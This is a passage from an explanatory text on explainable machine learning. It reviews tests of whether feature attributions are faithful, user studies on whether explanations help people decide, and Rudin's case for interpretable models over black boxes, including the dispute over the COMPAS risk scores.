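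They then ran ROAR on three photo datasets, training five networks for each setting. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after they removed 90% of the pixels.

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with Integrated Gradients | 29.41% |
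| VarGrad, with gradients | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels chosen by any of the three basic methods lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lowered it far more. Both make 15 maps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes their variance. Results on photographs of birds and food were similar. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods were worse than random at every level of removal, but their figures include a few exceptions. For example, Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three collections when 10% of the pixels were removed.

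The worse-than-random result also depends on how the pixels were ranked. The ranking used signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as one of the least important. When the scores were squared first, which removes the sign, the basic methods did only slightly better than random. This suggests that the signs partly caused the poor results.

A deeper problem is that retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. The new network can make up for a deleted feature by using a duplicate, as with the two records of one coin toss, so a faithful explanation appears to fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features could delay the fall in accuracy, and they removed different amounts of the input, hoping to see a sudden drop once the last copy was gone.

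A missing pixel in a photograph is easy to guess from its neighbours. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo tested whether methods do well on ROAR simply because they remove large blocks of pixels. They removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using any explanation to choose the pixels. Retrained networks scored 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed a single random rectangle.

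They next blurred the maps produced by real methods. Blurring uses neither the picture nor the network, so it cannot add information about what the network did. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. Blurring improved the score in 78 comparisons and the other smoothing in 76 under ROAD, a 2022 variant designed to stop the shape of the holes from revealing the label.

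Song and colleagues also prove that a worse explanation can get a better score. In a simplified version of their proof, a label always equals the first of two independent coin tosses. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second toss. A faithful explanation marks the second toss, and after that toss is removed, a new model can still predict the label from the first. An explanation that always marks the first toss, whatever the model does, gets a better score because removing that toss leaves a new model nothing to predict the label from. ROAR therefore measures where the useful information is in the data, which matches what the model used only if the model found that information.

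This casts doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, though it doesn't show that their maps are wrong. It may also explain a result in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning (2019)*, which ran ROAR on a collection of small images and found that Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse blobs, was among the best methods while Integrated Gradients did poorly. Song and colleagues want researchers to keep using ROAR, but recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its score.

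A 2025 alternative called F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network once, on images with randomly chosen parts missing, and then uses it to test every explanation method. This trains the network to handle missing parts without showing it the pattern of missing parts that a particular explanation produces.

### Rigging the model in advance

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 to test LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each model used at most ten words for any review, then counted how many of those words LIME found. It found more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model.

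This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words. However, the models could largely be understood without LIME, and the count didn't test whether each word got the right amount of credit. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) faced the same limitation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They generated images by rule so that they would know the correct saliency map, but this restricted them to very simple models, and the results didn't show what would happen with more complex ones.

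Nobody knows the correct map of which pixels matter to a network, so in 2019 Yang and Kim tested explanation methods by comparing two networks. They pasted objects into pictures of scenes, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. If the picture shows a dog in a bedroom, the dog's pixels should matter more to the first network than to the second. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to mark pixels as important when they weren't.

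People often use explanations to look for faults they don't yet know about, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in 2022. They trained networks to rely on cues planted in the images, such as a tag or a blurred background, and checked whether three kinds of explanation revealed the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The three kinds were feature attributions, concept tests such as TCAV, and methods that list the most influential training examples. None was effective when the cue was unknown, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as blur. The attributions also sometimes made it look as if a network relied on a planted cue when it did not.

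The second fault is at least as serious as the first, because it could lead an analyst to discard a sound model. Saliency maps can help people find an unexpected cue, as they did with the source tag on the horse photographs, but that tag was visible text in a corner. If a network relies on the blur behind a dog, the map may still highlight the dog's outline, and nobody will suspect the blur.

### Altering the input slightly

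If two applicants are almost identical and get the same decision, most people would expect them to get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed measuring this in 2018 by finding the nearby input whose explanation differs most for its distance:

instability at x = the largest value of |E(x) − E(x′)| / |x − x′| for x′ near x

E is the explanation, written as a list of numbers, and the bars mean distance. The tested explanations did not do well, and LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods. Some of LIME's instability is to be expected because it samples at random.

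Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that two images that look identical to a person and get the same classification from a network can have very different saliency maps. They tested methods including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

Dombrowski and colleagues explained this instability geometrically in 2019. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. For the model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the surface bends at a right-angled corner. The points (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) lie on either side of such a corner. The output is 1 at both, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. The inputs are 0.014 apart and the explanations 1.41 apart, so the instability is at least 100.

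ReLU networks have many such folds. Dombrowski and colleagues found that replacing each ReLU with a smoother curve when calculating the explanation made it more stable. Strictly speaking, the result is an explanation of a smoothed copy of the network.

Stability is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. In the two-input example, the model does switch from one input to the other, so an explanation that switched less would describe it less accurately. An explanation that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable but useless. Still, an unstable explanation is a poor choice for a letter to an applicant, who will read it as a fact about his case when a trivial difference in the data might have reversed it.

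Slack and colleagues found in 2019 that someone who wants to hide a model's bias can build the model so that LIME and SHAP do not show it.

### Do the tests agree?

If several tests measure faithfulness, they should favour the same methods. Tomsett and colleagues checked this in 2019 with three tests that delete pixels without retraining the model. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, using an image network that was 86% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

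The first test deletes pixels from most to least important and averages the fall in the network's output over L deletions:

AOPC = [ 1 / (L + 1) ] × Σ [ f(x) − f(x with the top k pixels replaced) ]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and the sum runs from k = 1 to L. If the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over three deletions, the drops from the starting value are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the AOPC is 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. A higher score is better. The second test deletes the least important pixels first, so a lower score is better. The third test uses the same calculation as the Faithfulness metric in IBM's toolkit, with pixels as the features.

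The rankings were inconsistent. In the first test, gradient × input ranked first when the researchers replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but Deep SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. In the second test, gradient × input ranked last, and the top two places went to the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. The edge detector therefore did well in a test of faithfulness to the network without using the network at all. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these with another plain colour removes little that the network needs.

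In the third test, the average score for every method was close to 0. The correlation between these scores and those from the first test, over all the images, was also low, ranging from 0.00 for Deep SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any version of any test was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. A method that scores best on average over 10,000 pictures may therefore give a poor map of the picture a user cares about.

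Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied a single network and showed only that such tests *can* be unreliable. That possibility still makes a single faithfulness score hard to trust, including the one in IBM's toolkit. The problem was still open in 2025, when, according to Song and colleagues, other researchers proposed ways to estimate how inconsistent the measures are.

### When the methods disagree

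Without a dependable test, a user might run several methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

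The data scientists mostly didn't mind if the numbers differed, because they knew that LIME and SHAP produce different kinds of number. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures such as:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign.

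The refused loan applicant illustrates these measures. When SHAP compares him with approved applicants, it attributes −31 percentage points to his income and −24 to his missed payments. When it compares him with refused applicants, it attributes +11 and −13. With k = 2, feature agreement is 1 because both lists contain the same two features, rank agreement is 0 because their order is reversed, and sign agreement is 0.5 because only missed payments keeps its sign. Yet both explanations are correct, and both come from SHAP.

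Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network trained to predict defendants' COMPAS risk scores from seven features. Feature agreement was fairly high for the top five features, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. Agreement was lower on stricter measures. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants.

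The methods generally disagreed more when the data had more features. They agreed less on credit data with 20 features than on the COMPAS data. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of the picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

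Some of the disagreement is reasonable because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the model's output is to each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to that output. Agreement within a pair isn't independent confirmation, because the two methods use such similar calculations.

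The data scientists had no good way to settle such conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem (2023)* proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer choose how much agreement to aim for. This would spare users some confusion. But it changes the model without showing which explanation of the original was right, and the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

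### A limit on what attributions can show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied mathematically whether a person who sees only a feature's attribution can work out what the model would do if that feature changed a little. For example, the refused applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise his score.

Suppose two models take income as their only input, and both use an income of 40 thousand as the baseline. The table shows their scores.

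| Income in thousands | 30 | 32 | 34 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The applicant earns 30 thousand. Income is the only feature, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have to attribute the whole difference from the baseline to it, which is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 in both models. Earning 2 thousand more would raise his score by 0.1 in model A and lower it by 0.1 in model B. The attribution is correct in both cases, but he cannot tell from it which model he is dealing with.

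The theorem says that this can always happen under the following conditions:

- The method is complete: its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- The method is also linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the person is asking about.
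- The model could be any member of a rich family that includes functions made of straight pieces, such as model B. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Now suppose somebody uses the attribution to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each behaviour when it is the true one, in the worst case over all models in the family. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that:

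specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always giving the same answer gives 0 for one and 1 for the other. Either way the total is 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better result than guessing. The proof generalises the table by showing that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model with both, because the model's outputs between the applicant and the baseline can be chosen to produce that attribution.

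The same reasoning applies to an attribution of zero, which people often take to mean that a feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values were not enough to support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

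The theorem concerns the worst case, and a real bank's model may never behave like model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that attributions can fail in less extreme cases. They describe a family of simple curves for which the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time, on average over the family and for suitable baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image result is less striking because each feature was a single pixel, and one pixel seldom has much effect on a model's output.

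The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear. On the loan formula, SHAP's −0.5 for an income 10 thousand below average correctly implies that each extra thousand adds 0.05. The theorem also does not rule out using the plain gradient, which shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. A bank could also exclude model B by restricting its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, though the applicant would then know the direction of income's effect without an attribution.

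The theorem does not imply that attributions are unfaithful. An attribution of −0.5 accurately describes how the applicant's score differs from the baseline, but an explanation can be exactly right and still fail to answer the question. This problem differs from Rudin's 2019 objection that explanations of black boxes cannot match the original model perfectly.

To find out what would happen if a feature changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model many times. Twenty runs with different incomes would be enough to distinguish model A from model B, while Kernel SHAP can need far more runs to explain one decision. The number of runs rises quickly if several features change together. Trying 20 values for each of two features takes 400 runs, and for ten features about 10 trillion, so someone still has to choose which changes to test.

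## Testing whether explanations help people

To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people do. A loan officer can receive a faithful explanation of a model's prediction and still decide badly. She may misread it, treat it as a reason to stop checking the prediction, or learn nothing new from it.

### What a user study has to measure

A good study tests at least one of three abilities: predicting the model's output on a new case, catching the model's mistakes, and making better decisions. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a loan officer who has memorized the scoring formula can predict every score but still miss an extra zero that a clerk typed in an applicant's income.

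Satisfaction and trust are weaker measures. Satisfaction reflects plausibility, and more trust is only an improvement if the model deserves it.

Even better decisions need a careful comparison. Suppose an officer and a model each judge the same 100 applications, with these results:

| | Officer right on her own | Officer wrong on her own |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 60 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 10 |

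On her own she judges 70 applications correctly, and the model gets 80 right. If an explanation persuades her to accept everything the model recommends, her score also rises to 80, but she is now wrong about 10 applications that she would have judged correctly. Those 10 errors are due to overreliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, would be rejecting the model's advice on the 20 applications where she needed it. An explanation that helped her tell good advice from bad could raise her score to 90.

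A study of whether explanations help people needs one group that sees the model's predictions without explanations and another that works unaided. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research on explanation styles for looking only at overreliance and for not comparing people's decisions with those they would have made without the AI.

### The wolves and the snow

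The best-known early study had neither comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a test of a classifier that labelled pictures as huskies or wolves. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches that mattered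 most to each prediction, and answered again.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

The rise from 12 to 25 is large and specific, so LIME probably did help the students notice the snow. But the study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have spotted the pattern on a second look, or guessed from the repeated question that something was wrong. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the study didn't include a good classifier, so an explanation that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same result.

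The students also had an easy fault to find, because snow is easier to recognise than the blurred backgrounds in the 2022 tests with planted cues.

### Asking people to read saliency maps

The TCAV paper reports a harder test using its captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The researchers already knew roughly how much each network relied on the picture or the caption, and they asked 50 crowd workers to judge this from saliency maps.

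Each worker did six tasks on one network, covering three kinds of object and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated, out of ten, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. With the maps, workers got the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

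This is good evidence against relying on such maps alone, though it doesn't show whether the maps were unfaithful or the workers misread them. It also doesn't show that TCAV is easier to understand, because the researchers compared TCAV's scores with the correct answer themselves rather than asking the workers to interpret them.

### Showing people the whole formula

If an explanation were certain to be faithful, any failure would have to come from how people used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues came close to this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by showing people the model itself. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants in total and were preregistered, meaning that they published their hypotheses before collecting data.

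Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula much like the bank's. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price in nearly every case, so only the presentation differed.

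The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Everyone with a model would have done better on typical apartments by copying its predictions.

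They also said they were slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more. A researcher who measured only confidence would have reported a benefit.

The study used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to normal American levels.

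The third experiment, with about 1,000 people, asked for an estimate before showing the model. This let the researchers measure how far each person moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The simple, visible formula had no more influence on people's estimates than the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at catching the model's mistakes. They had already looked closely at each apartment before seeing any coefficients that could distract them.

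To test that idea, a fourth experiment warned some of its 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price than people who didn't. Among those who were warned, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers had probably overloaded people.

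The participants were crowd workers on a flat fee, so they had little incentive to study the formula, and a professional valuer might have used it better. But the fee was the same for everyone within each experiment, so it can't explain the differences between groups. The experiments show convincingly that people can understand a model better without getting better at using it.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

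In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive, a task people are naturally poor at. A linear classifier got 87% of the reviews right. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

| What the worker saw with the review | Accuracy |
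|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier. When workers saw the heatmap without the classifier's answer, their accuracy improved only slightly, and the gain may have come from the three practice reviews. One worker had noticed that the deceptive practice review used "my" and "I" a lot, and looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

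With the answer, the heatmap added more than 10 points. This could mean that workers used it to judge when the classifier was right, or just that it persuaded them to agree more often. The figures favour the second explanation. Workers with the heatmap agreed with the classifier on 78.7% of reviews. If they had agreed that often whether or not it was right, their accuracy would have been:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%

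They actually scored 72.5%, so nearly all the benefit came from agreeing with an accurate classifier. If the classifier had been right only half the time, they would have scored 50% by agreeing with it just as often.

Lai and Tan also tried a fake heatmap that shaded words at random. It too raised workers' agreement with the classifier significantly, to 73.4%. The real heatmap raised it more, so workers got some information from which words were shaded. Even a false statement that the classifier was only 50% accurate made people agree with the classifier more than no statement did. Adding that this meant "5 out of 10 times" removed the effect.

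### Who used explanations at work

In 2019, most of the explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers, not crowd workers. The engineers used them to debug their own models, and few explanations were meant for the people affected by the models' decisions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) bases these findings on two sets of interviews. In the first set of about twenty interviews, teams in technology and finance that did not yet use explanation tools described what they wanted from them. The second set covered how organisations had used explanations, and about a third of those interviewed came from non-profit organisations such as universities and think tanks.

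It matters, then, whether engineers and data scientists understand these tools. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this by planting common faults in data on people's incomes. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The predictions of a model trained on this data then jumped at age 38.

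The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for six such problems. Six participants used InterpretML to examine an additive model, and five used SHAP to examine a model made of decision trees. Any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem counted as finding it, but participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Only 4 of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and one person said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Even so, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

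Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to mention suspicions, and no less willing to put the model into use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not.

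In the study, people using InterpretML read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP and found the work less demanding. The tools explained different models, which may account for some of the difference. No group worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether either tool was better than having none. Some participants accepted a chart without questioning it despite their expertise in machine learning.

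### The evidence by 2026

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people chose the right option, and gave the two kinds of help to separate groups, formed randomly or otherwise. The results are standardised differences, which are the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by how much accuracy varies from person to person.

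| Comparison | People | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first difference is about 5 points and the second is less than 1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer, as it did with the hotel reviews.

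Even the small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate. In studies with a high risk of bias, for example because the researchers dropped many participants from the analysis, the difference from AI alone was 0.28. In studies with a low risk it was 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation had no significant effect. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, from 2022, also found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone.

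An average effect near zero can hide gains on some decisions and losses on others. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes the results for clinicians as mixed and identifies overreliance as the most common error in studies of people making decisions with AI.

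The effect may also depend on the person. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions improved people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. Most designers would expect the opposite, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds a system around it.

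### Blaming the task or the interface

One defence of explanations is that nobody had taught the participants how to use them. Lai and Tan suggest tutorials, since their workers had only three practice reviews. The heatmap also didn't show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", so even a careful worker would have struggled to check how the classifier had reached its answer. But Kaur and colleagues gave their participants standard tutorials, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

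Another reply is that many experiments use the wrong people and the wrong tasks. Someone who can't recognise a fake review can't tell whether a reason for calling it fake is any good. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments with experts doing realistic work: factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Both groups did better when they saw heatmaps alongside the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. This is strong evidence that explanations can help. A plausible reason is that a radiologist who sees a heatmap over healthy tissue has grounds to overrule the AI.

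A related idea is that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. The 2024 review of collective intelligence cites a study that used this reasoning to find cases where explanations reduced overreliance. On this view, an explanation helps if checking it is easier than doing the task yourself. Checking a highlighted defect is easier than searching for one, but a loan officer would often have to judge the whole application to know whether a list of SHAP values made sense.

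Haag makes a more general argument, based on a theory that people perform best when the form of the information fits the task. Many studies compare types of explanation without checking whether any suits the decision. This could explain why the type made no difference on average. But when Haag removed five outlying results from the comparison with AI alone, the rest were fairly consistent, with a difference of 0.10. If some tasks had suited explanations much better than others, the results should have varied more.

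The argument about interfaces has the best experimental support, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a single warning removed the harm caused by showing people the model's formula. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding a model's details until somebody wants them. A bank could adopt all three ideas cheaply, but the warning and the early estimate work without explaining the model. The warning describes the apartment, and it improved estimates overall, even among people who never saw the formula.

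## Deciding whether to use an interpretable model instead

A bank can avoid much of the trouble of testing explanations by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, journal version 2019), which is about decisions that can badly damage someone's life, such as those on bail, medical treatment and credit.

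### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what the black box does. She argues that this second model cannot be completely faithful to the black box. If it were, the two would be the same, and the explanation could replace the original.

This argument is sound for a surrogate of the whole model, but many explanations aren't meant to imitate the model. "The missed payments took 1.2 points off the score" is completely faithful to the loan formula, although nobody could reconstruct the formula from it. Whether that incompleteness matters depends on the explanation's purpose. The relevance maps that revealed the source tag on horse photographs did not explain the whole classifier, but they gave the researchers something to test, which was enough. Rudin accepts part of this. She describes a network that relied on the word "portable"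 in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, and writes that even explaining the black box would have exposed the problem.

Rudin also objects that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. People who can't tell when it is wrong have no reason to trust any particular explanation, or the model behind it. But a loan officer who knows the range of incomes for which the missed-payments rule is always right can rely on it within that range. A developer looking for bugs can also use an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because she will check each lead anyway. An applicant who receives a single letter can't check the explanation, so Rudin's objection holds for him.

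Rudin also warns that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features, as in the coin example. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could predict the model's output fairly well from race and wrongly suggest that the model used it. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which seems right, since a summary can still be useful.

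Rudin bases her objection to saliency maps on a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map of the evidence for a husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute. She argues that a map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. This is only one picture, and Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog when both are present. But if a picture contains a single object, the maps for the right class and for an absurd one may both highlight it. Finding out what the network does with that region takes another method, such as testing for a concept or editing the photograph. Rudin's example also suggests the simple precaution of generating a map for a plainly wrong class and checking whether it looks different.

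The case for interpretable models depends on their not being far less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns make sense to a person. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

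Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. When data is limited, many different models may predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large set probably contains one that people can understand. This isn't guaranteed, so someone has to check for each new problem, and she admits that finding such a model can take more computation and expertise than training a black box.

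### What ProPublica could infer about COMPAS

COMPAS, the secret program for assessing criminal risk, is Rudin's main example. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had medium or high scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores.

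ProPublica also fitted a surrogate for COMPAS, a logistic regression that predicted whether someone would get a medium or high score. Its inputs were race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend, the regression gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26% if he is black, an increase of 45%. ProPublica's main article reported the 45% and said the test had "isolated the effect of race".

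Rudin objects that the regression shows only that race helps to predict the score, not that COMPAS uses race or a substitute for it. The regression lacked most of the questionnaire answers that COMPAS uses, and it could have misrepresented the effect of age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out that effect. They reasoned that the lowest score at each age belongs to somebody with nothing else that raises their score, so it shows what age alone contributes. COMPAS's documentation gave a formula in which age has a constant weight, so these lowest scores should have fallen in a straight line as age increased. Instead, they fell fastest among the young.

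ProPublica's published table uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so the three researchers are not quite right that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. But bands have a similar problem. The regression treats everyone aged 25 to 45 alike, although the researchers estimate that the contribution of age falls by about 0.8 points between those ages, nearly half of its total fall between 18 and 70. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so the regression could have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

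Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of age's contribution from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the rest, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error in all eight comparisons, but only by 1.5% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, but acknowledged that only its designers could verify this.

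Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the published formula was an informal description and that its guide for practitioners did not cover how variables were transformed. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took the reply as a sign that they had been right about age. The reply also supports their wider point, since outsiders had been analysing a formula that the company did not consider complete.

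Northpointe had a stronger case about the size of the model. Rudin had written that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if 1% of answers were wrong, most questionnaires would contain a mistake. Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of them. At the same error rate, about 73% of people would have a mistake in 130 answers and about 23% would have one in 26, which is still a lot of people for a bail decision.

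### Three rules that did as well

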